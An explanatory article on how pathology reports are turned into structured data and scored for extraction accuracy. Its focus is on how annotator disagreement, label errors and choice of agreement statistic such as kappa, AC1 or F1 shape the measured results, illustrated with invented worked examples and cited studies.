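# Annotation disagreement and label errors in measuring the accuracy of information extraction from pathology reports

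## How a pathology report becomes data and an accuracy score

In a pathology report, a pathologist, a doctor who examines cells and tissue under a microscope, describes what a biopsy or an operation removed and gives a diagnosis. For cancer, the report is the main written source on the type of tumour and how far it has spread. Much of the report is prose, but cancer registries, researchers and hospital auditors need the same facts as database entries. Information extraction software reads the prose and fills in those entries. To measure the software's accuracy, evaluators compare its entries with reference labels, which are values that a person, or sometimes another model, has recorded for the same reports. The accuracy score is the rate at which the two agree. Some labels are wrong and others are open to argument, so the score depends on the labels as well as on the software.

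### What a report contains and who needs it

The National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports*, a fact sheet for patients, lists the usual parts of a report: a gross description (how the specimen looks to the naked eye), a microscopic description, a final diagnosis and sometimes comments. These parts contain the facts that databases need. Grade is how abnormal the cells look. Stage is the extent of the cancer, and pathologists usually write their part of it as a code such as pT2 N0, where T stands for the tumour and N for the lymph nodes. A margin is the edge of the removed tissue. A margin or lymph node is positive if the pathologist finds cancer cells in it. Breast cancer reports also give results for markers such as oestrogen receptor and the protein HER2, which help doctors choose a treatment.

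One operation often yields several specimens, which pathologists usually letter A, B, C. SNOMED International's *General cancer report structure* treats each as a separate part. In a colon cancer report, the diagnosis belongs to a piece of colon, while the evidence on spread to the lymph nodes comes from other parts. Results that arrive after the pathologist has issued the report go into an addendum. This may change the original diagnosis, according to *Pathological Examinations*, a training module for registrars from SEER, the US cancer surveillance programme. SEER's companion module on breast cancer, *Pathology Report*, adds that marker results are often in an addendum or a separate molecular report. Anyone who reads only the main text will record these results as "not stated".

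Pathologists record these facts either as narrative, in their own sentences and phrases, or in a checklist format called synoptic, which puts each answer next to the name of its item ("Tumor size: 5.5 cm"). The College of American Pathologists' *Definition of Synoptic Reporting* (2018) includes a kidney report that contains every required fact but does not meet the definition, because the facts run together without their item names. Pathologists still choose how to word the answers in a synoptic report. Under the College's *Cancer protocols frequently asked questions*, accredited laboratories must use the format in at least 90% of reports on the definitive removal of a primary invasive cancer. Diagnostic biopsies, metastases and recurrences are exempt.

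The effect of a report's format depends on the software. In *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, McPhaul, Kreimeyer and colleagues (2026) ran two systems on 330 pancreatic cancer reports from Johns Hopkins Hospital, of which 72.1% were mainly narrative. The system built on a language model had an error rate of 4.6% on narrative reports and 1.1% on synoptic ones. An older system, built on rules and a structured medical vocabulary, had error rates of 21.4% and 3.3%. People also find narrative reports hard. In *AI Tackles Pathology Report Complexity* (Allerton, 2026), Ghulam Rasool, who develops extraction systems, said that even experienced abstractors often have to interpret or reconcile what they read.

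Cancer registries have the most regular need for the data. US law and practice require over 1.9 million new cancer cases to be registered each year, and registrars still do much of the reading by hand. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, report that this work takes multiple hours per case and that a state registry's combined data can take up to three years to be ready for research. Biobanks also need the data because each stored sample must have a diagnosis attached, as Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026) note in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*. Shankar, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, cite error rates of 5% to 20% for manual work by experienced abstractors.

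### From a list of fields to reference labels

An evaluation starts from a list of fields and the values allowed in each. Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, used 25 fields for 1,113 mouth cancer reports from a hospital in Kolkata. Grade could be well, moderately or poorly differentiated, or blank. A blank meant the report did not state the grade, and it counted as a label like any other. Because some of their models could only choose from a list, they turned measurements into ranges and put any value on a boundary into the lower range. *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) covered ten cancers. A field such as grade has different allowed values in different organs, so its 60 field names became 192 fields to score.

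Annotation guidelines then specify how to turn the report's wording into a value. Under the rules in SEER's training module, for example, the microscopic description of a tumour takes precedence if it disagrees with the gross description, and the registrar records only the largest of several dimensions. Teams usually find gaps in their guidelines by trying them out. In *Prompt, Plan, Extract*, Pathak, Peng and colleagues (2026) had annotators label overlapping sets of 10 to 22 lung cancer reports in three rounds. After each round, the team refined the guidelines, and disagreements were settled in consensus meetings and by an expert. The team tracked agreement partly with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. They labelled the remaining 286 reports only after these three rounds.

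Who produced the labels varies a good deal from study to study. Chow and colleagues had two pathologists label all 893 of their hospital's reports, starting from a model's draft, with a third, senior pathologist to adjudicate. McPhaul and colleagues relied on one trained research specialist, and a second abstractor checked 33 reports. Mallick and Roy took their labels from a clinical database that staff had filled in during routine care. A clinician and a pathologist had checked the database against the reports. Fuchs and colleagues used a hospital registry's entries for 5,939 patients as the reference labels.

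The systems tested are of three broad types. In a rule-based system, developers write patterns and word lists by hand, which is laborious because pathologists can write the same thing in many ways. *Development of message passing-based graph convolutional networks for classifying cancer pathology reports* lists several for grade 3 alone. European registries still commonly use rules, according to *Automated data collection in cancer care* (2025). A trained system learns from labelled reports which wording corresponds to which value. In March 2024, the National Cancer Institute described a trained system that was running in 19 registries and automatically coded 23% to 27% of reports, with over 98% accuracy. A prompted system is a general-purpose language model that receives the report, the field list and written instructions, but is not trained on labelled reports. Fuchs and colleagues based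 their prompts on the registries' data dictionary and coding manual.

Which type of system scores best depends heavily on the test. Chow and colleagues compared all of them on 242 reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public US research collection. Their prompted local model matched 77% of single-valued fields, a commercial model 75%, hand-written rules 65% and a trained model 40%. (The paper's discussion section gives somewhat different figures but the same ranking.) In Pathak and colleagues' comparison, the trained system did better, with an F1 of 0.960 against 0.893 for the best prompted one. Training data probably explains much of the reversal. Chow's trained model had learned from a Taiwanese hospital's reports, while Pathak's training and test reports came from a single hospital and were labelled by the same annotators.

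### The scores

Five scores cover most of the literature:

- Field accuracy is the share of single field values that match the reference labels.
- Exact-match accuracy is the share of reports in which every field matches.
- Precision is the share of the values returned by the system that match a label.
- Recall is the share of the labelled values that the system returned.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either of them is low.

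Pathak and colleagues' trained system returned 637 values that matched a label (true positives) and 38 that did not (false positives), and it missed 15 labelled values (false negatives). Its precision is therefore 637/675, or 0.944, its recall is 637/652, or 0.977, and its F1 is 0.960.

Field accuracy counts a blank answer as correct when the label is also blank, while F1, computed as above, ignores the pair. This difference matters for facts that pathologists often leave out. In Mallick and Roy's data, the label for tumour thickness was blank in 711 of 1,113 reports, so a program that never returned a thickness would have 64% accuracy on that field. Accuracy can also be high without blanks if most reports have the same label. In 96.4% of the reports, 18 or more lymph nodes were examined, so a program could reach that accuracy by giving the same answer every time.

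Field accuracy can be much higher than exact-match accuracy, because an exact match requires every field in a report to be right. Mallick and Roy's best model matched 98.6% of field values but got all 25 fields right in only 73.3% of reports. A smaller model matched 91.8% of field values but got only 5.7% of reports completely right. A single weak field limits exact-match accuracy. The smaller model got the tumour's pattern of invasion right in only 39.9% of reports, so its exact-match accuracy could not have been higher than that.

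The names of accuracy measures can be misleading. Chow and colleagues report an "exact-match accuracy" of 92.0%, averaged over the ten organs. This is a field accuracy, because they count a match when a single value is the same as its label, character for character. Shankar and colleagues reviewed nine studies of breast cancer reports and found best accuracies from 87.7% to 97.4%. They warned against comparing these figures because the studies differed in fields, report formats and definitions of accuracy.

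Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a match. Pathak and colleagues converted units, so that 70 mm equalled 7.0 cm, and treated "G2" and "moderately differentiated" as the same grade. Fuchs and colleagues corrected a few common formatting errors and marked every other invalid code as wrong. The choice of fields can matter even more. On the public US reports, Chow and colleagues' prompted model scored 77.5%, but the same answers scored 88.0% when they left out 13 fields with known documentation problems, such as marker tests that older reports often lack.

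### Tissue, text and label

An error can enter when the pathologist examines the tissue under the microscope, when the pathologist writes the report, or when an annotator or a registry records the label.

Pathologists sometimes disagree about the same slides, which is why patients can ask for a second opinion, according to the National Cancer Institute's fact sheet. Extraction accuracy doesn't measure this disagreement, because the software's output is checked against the report and not the tissue. If the report gives grade 2 and the software returns grade 2, the extraction is correct, even if another pathologist would have called the tumour grade 3.

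Pathologists also leave things out of their reports. *One state, many questions* (2026) describes a system that reads slides directly, but its test labels came from 8,138 written reports. Grade was available in 67% of them, invasion of lymph or blood vessels in 63% and invasion of nerves in 18%. The paper therefore calls its slide-level scores "agreement with the report where the report speaks". If a report omits a feature, the test cannot measure whether the system read that feature correctly from the slide.

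An extraction system reads a pathology report, and an evaluator checks its answers against labels that are assumed to reflect the text faithfully. Measured accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels. If some labels are wrong, it can differ from true accuracy, which is the share of answers that match what the pathologist wrote.

A registry entry can be right about the patient but have no support in the pathology report, even when the registrar has been careful. For example, SEER's breast module directs registrars to the mammogram or ultrasound if the pathology report does not give the tumour's position within the breast. A program that sees only the report could match such an entry only by luck. The graph-network study could have had the same problem because it took its labels from the registries' record of the whole case. Fuchs and colleagues reduced the problem by also giving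 their models radiology reports, operative notes and other documents.

Some reference records also contradict themselves. Mallick and Roy wrote nine rules that every consistent report should follow, such as having no positive nodes if the case is staged as node-negative, and 23 of their reference records broke at least one. They count these among the database's errors. But their best model's answers also broke a rule in 22 reports, so some of the contradictions may be in the reports themselves.

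### An invented report

A short made-up report is enough to show most of the difficulties:

> Specimen A, left breast: invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2, with focal ductal carcinoma in situ.
>
> Specimen B, left axillary node: suspicious for metastatic carcinoma.
>
> Specimen C, right breast: atypical ductal hyperplasia, no evidence of malignancy.

Invasive ductal carcinoma is a cancer that began in the milk ducts and has grown into the tissue around them. In ductal carcinoma in situ, the cancer cells are still confined to the ducts. Atypical ductal hyperplasia is an overgrowth of abnormal cells that is not cancer. The report's database row appears below with one field per line, to make room for the allowed values.

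| Field | Allowed values | Value in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the cancer | left, right, both, not stated | left |
| Histological type | a fixed list of tumour types | invasive ductal carcinoma |
| Grade | 1, 2, 3, not stated | 2 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | present, absent, not stated | present |
| Axillary node status | positive, negative, suspicious, not stated | suspicious |
| Tumour size | millimetres, not stated | not stated |
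| Margins | positive, negative, not stated | not stated |
| HER2 | positive, negative, equivocal, not stated | not stated |

The row has room for only one cancer, so it omits specimen C. It also omits the word "focal". The node field can record "suspicious" only because whoever wrote the list of allowed values thought to include it. If the only choices were "positive" and "negative", two careful annotators could easily disagree.

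Suppose a system returns "positive" for the node and matches the row in every other field. Its field accuracy on this report is seven out of eight, or 87.5%, and the report fails the exact-match test. Excluding blanks, the system returned five values, four of which match the five labelled values, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If the annotator had instead entered "positive" and the system had returned "suspicious", all the scores would be the same, even though the system's value would be correct and the label wrong.

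## Measuring how far two annotators agree

Researchers measure how reliable a set of labels is by having two annotators label the same reports separately, then comparing their answers before anyone settles the differences. Labelling every report twice doubles the work, so teams often do this for only a sample, and many publish no result. Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports*, examined 164 studies and found that only 56 gave a figure for agreement between annotators. Most of these used Cohen's kappa, with values from 0.43 to 1. A kappa is hard to interpret without the counts used to calculate it, because the same number of disagreements can produce very different values.

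### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators record the same value. Suppose they read 200 reports and answer yes or no to one question, such as whether the tumour has invaded a blood vessel. The table gives invented counts for a common finding and a rare one.

| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators answer yes | 94 | 4 |
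| Only annotator A answers yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only annotator B answers yes | 6 | 6 |
| Both annotators answer no | 94 | 184 |
| Raw agreement | 188/200 = 0.94 | 188/200 = 0.94 |

Two people who answered at random would still agree on some of the reports. Cohen's kappa discounts this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own overall rate of yes answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

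For the common finding, each annotator answers yes in 100 of 200 reports, a rate of 0.5. By chance, both would answer yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of reports and both would answer no in another 0.25, so Pe is 0.50. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.44/0.50 = 0.88.

For the rare finding, each annotator answers yes in 10 of 200 reports, a rate of 0.05. The chance of two yes answers is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and the chance of two no answers is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so Pe is 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.035/0.095, or about 0.37.

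The annotators disagree on 12 reports in both cases. Kappa is lower for the rare finding because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and the annotators exceeded that by only 3.5 of a possible 9.5 percentage points. The same pattern appears in real pathology data. On the bone marrow reports used to test an extraction tool called Strata, raw agreement was 92.4% but kappa was only 0.54.

### Is the low value a flaw?

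Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 as a paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an extreme case with 100 items. Two raters both answer yes on 90 of them and disagree on the other 10, with each rater answering yes on 5. Their raw agreement is 0.90, but their kappa is −0.05.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which kappa rises because the annotators answer yes at different rates. Raw agreement is 0.60 in two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables. In one, the annotators answer yes to 60% and 70% of items, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, they answer yes to 60% and 30%, and kappa is 0.26. The annotators in the second table would agree less often by chance, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa.

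The first complaint has a good reply. Suppose annotator B answered no for the rare finding in all 200 reports without reading them. B would agree with A on 190, for a raw agreement of 0.95, slightly higher than the careful annotator's, but kappa would be 0. The careful annotator's kappa of 0.37 also reflects a real difficulty, since the two annotators agreed on only four of the 16 reports in which at least one of them answered yes. For a registry looking for the rare finding, those 16 reports matter far more than the 184 for which both annotators answered no.

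A rare finding does not always produce a low kappa. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists checked reports from two hospitals for internal errors, such as naming the wrong side of the body. Only 4.6% of 95,582 reports at the first hospital contained an error, yet the radiologists' kappa before they discussed their differences was 0.783. At the second hospital it was 0.850. If both radiologists flagged about 4.6% of the first hospital's reports, a kappa of 0.783 means that they agreed on roughly 98% of them. The invented annotators would need similarly high agreement to reach 0.88 on the rare finding, disagreeing on only about two of the 200 reports.

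However, kappa is unstable when a finding is rare. If the annotators had both answered yes in two of the 12 disputed reports, one where only the first annotator had said yes and one where only the second had, kappa for the rare finding would rise from 0.37 to 0.52. The same change would raise kappa for the common finding only from 0.88 to 0.90. Kappas are also not comparable between fields with very different frequencies, so a kappa of 0.37 for one field and 0.88 for another does not show that the annotators were more careless with the first.

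### Alternatives for yes/no fields

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. If a is the number of reports where both answer yes, d the number where both answer no, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement, then:

- positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)
- negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

For the rare finding, positive agreement is 8/20 = 0.40 and negative agreement is 368/380 = 0.97. Together, the two figures show that the annotators agree much less on the finding's presence than on its absence, which a single number can't show. For a field with more than two values, evaluators can calculate agreement on each value in the same way.

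Other statisticians have kept the single number but changed the correction for chance. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its chance term for a yes/no question is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two annotators' yes rates. This term never exceeds 0.5. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, Gwet objected that kappa's chance term can range from 0 to 1 when it should not exceed 0.5. For the rare finding, AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

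Shankar and Bangdiwala also tested PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, and Bangdiwala's B-statistic. PABAK is 2Po − 1. The B-statistic is (a² + d²) divided by the sum of two products, one of the annotators' yes totals and the other of their no totals. The next table gives all these measures for the invented counts. Its last column is for the annotator who never opened the reports.

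| Measure | Common finding | Rare finding | Rare finding, B always answers no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Positive agreement | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Negative agreement | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| B-statistic | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when most items fall into one category. That seems a doubtful advantage for rare findings in pathology reports. AC1, PABAK and the B-statistic are all slightly higher for the annotator who read nothing than for the one who read everything. Using them avoids the paradox but also obscures the problem that was visible in kappa. Positive and negative agreement, reported with the four counts, are probably the most useful figures for a field that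 records a rare finding.

### Ordered values, several annotators and missing labels

Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally. This is too crude for tumour grade, because entering grade 3 instead of grade 1 is a bigger mistake than entering grade 2 instead of grade 1. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the two grades. It equals 1 minus the total observed penalty divided by the total penalty expected by chance.

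Suppose two pairs of annotators each grade 200 tumours, and every annotator records grade 1 for 60 tumours, grade 2 for 80 and grade 3 for 60. Each pair disagrees on 28 tumours. The first pair's disagreements are all between neighbouring grades, while the second pair's are all between grades 1 and 3. Plain kappa is 0.79 for both pairs. With linear weights, which count a two-grade difference twice as much as a one-grade difference, weighted kappa is 0.83 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second. With quadratic weights, which count it four times as much, the values are 0.88 and 0.53. The choice of weights is largely a matter of judgement, so a weighted kappa means little unless researchers report the weights they used.

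Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all annotators' labels pooled together. It works for any number of annotators, for categories, ordered grades or measurements, and when some annotators skipped some reports. It does not solve the problem of rare findings. For the rare finding above, alpha is 0.370 and Cohen's kappa is 0.368. According to the documentation of GATE, a text-processing toolkit, alpha for unordered categories differs only slightly from a version of kappa that pools the annotators' labels.

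### The names for ranges of kappa

Papers often describe a kappa as "substantial" or "almost perfect". These terms come from a scale by Landis and Koch, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out in full:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial |
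| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide. Other researchers have proposed different scales. No one derived the boundaries from the harm that wrong labels do, so "substantial" agreement could be more than enough for a rough count of tumour types but far too low for a marker that decides a patient's treatment. On the Landis and Koch scale, the 12 disagreements in the invented example correspond to "almost perfect" agreement for the common finding but only "fair" agreement for the rare one.

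Landis and Koch's terms are even less suitable for measures other than kappa. In the psychiatric study, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses. On the same scale, their agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the terms to AC1.

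### When annotators mark phrases in the text

Some teams ask annotators to mark phrases in a report, such as every mention of a tumour site, instead of filling in a form. Kappa is awkward to use for this task because calculating it requires d, the number of items that both annotators left unmarked. Any run of words in a report could be a candidate phrase, so d could be almost any number.

Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that researchers can use F1 instead, by treating one annotator's marks as the reference and scoring the other's against them. Swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall, which leaves F1 unchanged. If *a* is the number of phrases both annotators marked, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only the first and only the second marked, F1 is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*). This is also the formula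 for positive agreement, and it doesn't require *d*, the number of phrases neither annotator marked.

They also showed that kappa approaches F1 as the number of shared negatives grows. Kappa can be written as

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When d is very large, the terms without d hardly matter, so kappa is approximately 2ad/[d(a + b) + d(a + c)]. Cancelling d gives 2a/(2a + b + c), which is F1. For the rare finding, with a = 4 and b = c = 6, kappa is 0.33 if d is 84, 0.37 if d is 184 and 0.397 if d is 1,984. F1 is 0.40 in all three cases.

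F1 still depends on what counts as the same phrase. In *Using text mining techniques to extract phenotypic information from the PhenoCHF corpus*, a study of heart failure records, one annotator marked "significant left atrial dilation" and the other only "left atrial dilation". For signs and symptoms in discharge summaries, F1 between the annotators was 0.69 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.97 when the phrases only had to overlap. The annotators nearly always marked the same signs and symptoms but often disagreed about which words to include.

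Comparing a system's F1 with the annotators' kappa is a mistake because the two are on different scales. *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports* made this comparison to test whether a program did as well as people. If a program matched annotator A as often as annotator B did on the common finding above, its F1 would be 0.94, and it would appear to beat the annotators, whose kappa was 0.88. Casey and colleagues found that in many radiology studies the agreement figure was not directly comparable with the system's score.

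### Blank and "not stated" values

Pathologists leave many facts out of their reports, so annotators often agree that there is nothing to record. How much this raises the agreement figure depends on the measure. Suppose 150 of 200 reports do not mention HER2, and both annotators enter "not stated" for all of them. Of the other 50, both enter "positive" for 20 and "negative" for 20. They disagree on the last 10, with each annotator entering "positive" for five and "negative" for five.

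| Measure | "Not stated" counted as a value | Only the 50 reports with a result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| F1 on recorded results | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Kappa's correction for chance doesn't remove the effect of the blanks. The annotators agreed perfectly on which reports mention HER2, but that is an easier task than reading the result, and the kappa of 0.88 combines the two. Calculating agreement for each value separates them, giving 1.00 for "not stated" and 0.80 for each of the other values.

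Leaving out the blanks creates a different problem, which is that the measure ignores results only one annotator found. Suppose one annotator had found a HER2 result that the other had missed in 10 of the 150 reports. Raw agreement over all the reports would fall to 0.90, and F1 to 0.73. Agreement on the reports for which both annotators recorded a result would still be 0.80, because it excludes those 10 reports.

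The label "not stated" needs extra care with two measures. Weighted kappa requires a distance between every pair of values, and "not stated" has no place on a scale from grade 1 to grade 3. Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing labels, but "not stated" is an annotator's judgement about the report, while an empty cell may only mean the annotator never reached it. If the software treats both as missing, alpha drops from 0.88 to 0.60 in this example.

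### Agreement field by field in a study of open-weight models

A single agreement figure for a whole set of labels can hide large differences between fields. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open-weight models on medical reports, mostly pathology reports, from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. A medical student labelled 1,252 Dutch melanoma reports, and a PhD student independently labelled a random 120 of them. The study lists their agreement for 15 fields.

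| Field | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mitosis count (dividing cells per mm²) | exact match | 0.99 |
| Size of the deposit in the sentinel node | exact match | 0.97 |
| Tumour thickness | exact match | 0.85 |
| Melanoma subtype | balanced accuracy | 0.91 |
| Location on the body | balanced accuracy | 0.82 |
| Melanoma in situ | balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| Ulceration | balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
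| Multiple primary melanomas | balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| Primary melanoma | balanced accuracy | 0.76 |
| Lymphatic invasion | balanced accuracy | 0.75 |
| Microsatellites (small nearby deposits) | balanced accuracy | 0.72 |
| Metastasis in the sentinel node | balanced accuracy | 0.60 |
| Report revises an earlier one | balanced accuracy | 0.59 |
| Mitoses described | balanced accuracy | 0.52 |
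| Specimen type | balanced accuracy | 0.48 |

Only the top three of these values are raw agreement, and none is a kappa. For fields with fixed categories, Spaanderman and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which takes one annotator as the reference, calculates how often the other gave the same answer within each category, and averages the results. In the rare-finding example, the second annotator matches 4 of the first's 10 yes answers and 184 of the 190 no answers, so balanced accuracy is (0.40 + 0.97)/2, or 0.68, while raw agreement is 0.94.

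The 0.48 for specimen type gives equal weight to each of the field's four categories, however few reports a category contains, so the annotators could have agreed on much more than 48% of the reports. The score is still poor, because an annotator who gave the same answer every time would get 0.25 if the other annotator used all four categories.

Balanced accuracy can also change depending on which annotator is the reference, which is odd for a measure of agreement between equals. Suppose annotator A answers yes for 10 of 200 reports, and annotator B answers yes for those 10 and 30 others. Balanced accuracy is 0.92 with A as the reference and 0.63 with B.

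The 0.99 for mitosis count is also less impressive than it looks, because the published formula counts every matching pair, apparently including fields that both annotators left blank. Annotators enter a count only if the report describes mitoses, and otherwise leave the field at "not specified". The same annotators reached only 0.52 on whether the report described mitoses at all. Much of that disagreement was probably between "no" and "not specified", since either answer leaves the count blank and so wouldn't lower agreement on it. The two sentinel node fields follow the same pattern, with 0.60 for whether there was a metastasis and 0.97 for its size.

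The study's lowest agreement values were for reports on soft-tissue tumours, not melanoma. Agreement was 0.38 on the reason for the request in English and 0.41 on specimen type in Dutch. These figures are imprecise because they come from about 50 double-read reports in each language. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.38 runs from 0.29 to 0.65.

Free-text fields use another statistic, cosine similarity, which measures how close two phrases are according to a language model. In the study by Spaanderman and colleagues, agreement on disease type was 0.89 in English and 0.91 in Dutch. But the same model gave "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck" a similarity of 0.77, and "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" a similarity of 0.96. The study warns about such opposites and recommends fixed categories where negation matters.

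They then averaged the fields and compared people with models. On the melanoma reports, the annotators' average was 0.76 and the highest-ranked model's was 0.81. On Czech sarcoma reports, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76. Each average mixes different statistics, and the models' scores measure how well a model matched the final labels, while the annotators' scores measure how well two independent readers matched each other.

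### From single fields to whole reports

Even rare disagreements affect many reports when each report has many fields. If two annotators agree on 97.3% of values, and disagreements in different fields are independent, they would agree on all 25 fields of a report about half the time (0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50).

Real disagreements are rarely independent. With 25 fields per report and a 2.7% disagreement rate, there are 0.675 disagreements per report on average. The share of reports that match completely could range from 32.5%, if no report has more than one disagreement, to 97.3%, if the disagreements are all concentrated in a few very confusing reports. The same reasoning applies when a system's output is compared with its labels. If errors were independent and all fields equally hard, the field accuracy of Mallick and Roy's best model would give 70% fully correct reports, slightly below the actual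 73.3%. For their smaller model the estimate is 12%, about twice the actual share, partly because a few fields were much harder than the rest.

### Agreement and correctness

Shankar and Bangdiwala distinguish reliability (agreement between two raters) from validity (agreement between a rater and a gold standard). Papers do not always keep the two separate. In *Rule-Based Information Extraction from Free-Text Pathology Reports*, Achilonu, Singh and colleagues (2022) had two annotators label 300 breast cancer reports and an expert resolve their differences. The kappas they report under the heading of inter-annotator agreement, from 92% to 100%, compare their software with the final labels, so they do not measure how often the two annotators agreed.

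Even a real kappa between two people measures only reliability. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to enter "positive" for any lymph node that the pathologist calls suspicious. Two careful annotators will agree perfectly, but their labels will overstate the pathologist's certainty. Annotators may also share a misunderstanding from their training or overlook the same addendum. If they both start from the same model's draft, as Chow and colleagues' pathologists did, they may both leave the same mistake in place.

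Raw agreement sets a minimum for the number of errors. On a yes/no question with one correct answer, exactly one annotator is wrong in each disagreement. The 12 disagreements in 200 reports therefore mean at least 12 wrong labels out of 400, or an average error rate of at least 3%. There is no corresponding maximum, because both annotators could be wrong on any of the 188 reports where they agree.

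## What a second annotator's check finds and what it misses

The wrong labels a second annotator can find depend on which reports they read and whether they can see the first label. Four designs are common, and the time they take differs widely. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, Lee, Vaid and colleagues (2025) timed two reviewers who answered 12 questions about each of 84 thyroid cancer reports. The faster one needed 1.4 minutes per report. The table applies that pace to an invented set of 10,000 labelled reports, in which a system's answer differs from the label 600 times.

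| Design | Extra readings | Hours | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent double annotation with adjudication | 10,000, plus the adjudicator's | 233 or more | How often two annotators agree |
| A second person checks visible labels | 10,000 | up to 233 | A minimum for the number of wrong labels |
| Two readers audit 600 random reports without seeing the labels | 1,200, plus the adjudicator's | 28 or more | The share of wrong labels, within a margin of error |
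| Someone reviews only the reports where system and label differ | 600 | 14 | Whether the system or the label is right more often when they differ |

### Two independent readings and an adjudicator

In independent double annotation, the two annotators don't see each other's answers, so they can't influence each other. An adjudicator resolves their disagreements, and the resolved answers become the reference labels.

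The adjudicator's workload depends on the questions. Lee and colleagues' two reviewers gave the same answer to 999 of 1,008 questions, so the second reviewer's 115 minutes turned up nine disagreements. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested a system on the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two experts agreed on 326 of 500 answers. Adjudication settled another 143, and the study excluded the last 31, nearly all because both experts had declined to answer. The exclusions are reasonable, since there was no agreed answer to mark against, but they mean that the score does not cover the questions experts found hardest.

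The adjudicator reads only the reports on which the annotators differ, so if both make the same mistake, it enters the reference labels. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used this design to extract facts from published articles and still found errors after adjudication. Adjudication had corrected roughly a third of the audited "data sharing" labels. The evaluators had mostly disagreed about what counted as data sharing, which more careful reading would not have resolved.

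*Automated medical chart review for breast cancer outcomes research* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2022) used a different rule for settling disagreements. Two senior medical students extracted 37 fields from 100 pathology reports and 11 fields from 100 operative reports, in which surgeons describe the operation. The students' kappa was 0.90 on the pathology reports and 0.50 on the operative reports. A breast surgeon then compared both students' datasets with the original reports and chose the more accurate one as the reference. Any mistakes in the chosen dataset therefore stayed in the reference, even where the other student had been right. Measured against that reference, the other student's accuracy was 96.0% on pathology reports and 90.5% on operative reports.

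The same two students produced both kappas, so the gap probably comes from the reports and the field definitions. Agreement was lowest for the type of immediate breast reconstruction, where the second student matched the reference only 60% of the time. Recall was 0.99 but precision was 0.66. The student seems to have entered reconstruction types that were not in the reference, which looks more like a different understanding of the instructions than carelessness.

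Teams that double-label only a sample, as Spaanderman and colleagues did, have to draw that sample from the labels they want to check, or the agreement figure may not apply to those labels. Pironet, Poirel and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning-Based Extraction of Breast Cancer Receptor Status*, divided 8,454 patient files from 2014 among seven annotators, with one annotator per file. Two of the study's authors later labelled 524 reports from 2017 independently, and their F1 against each other was 0.92 to 0.96. This agreement shows how well two well-prepared people can do the task, but it is weak evidence about the 2014 labels, which came from different reports and a larger team with varying clinical expertise.

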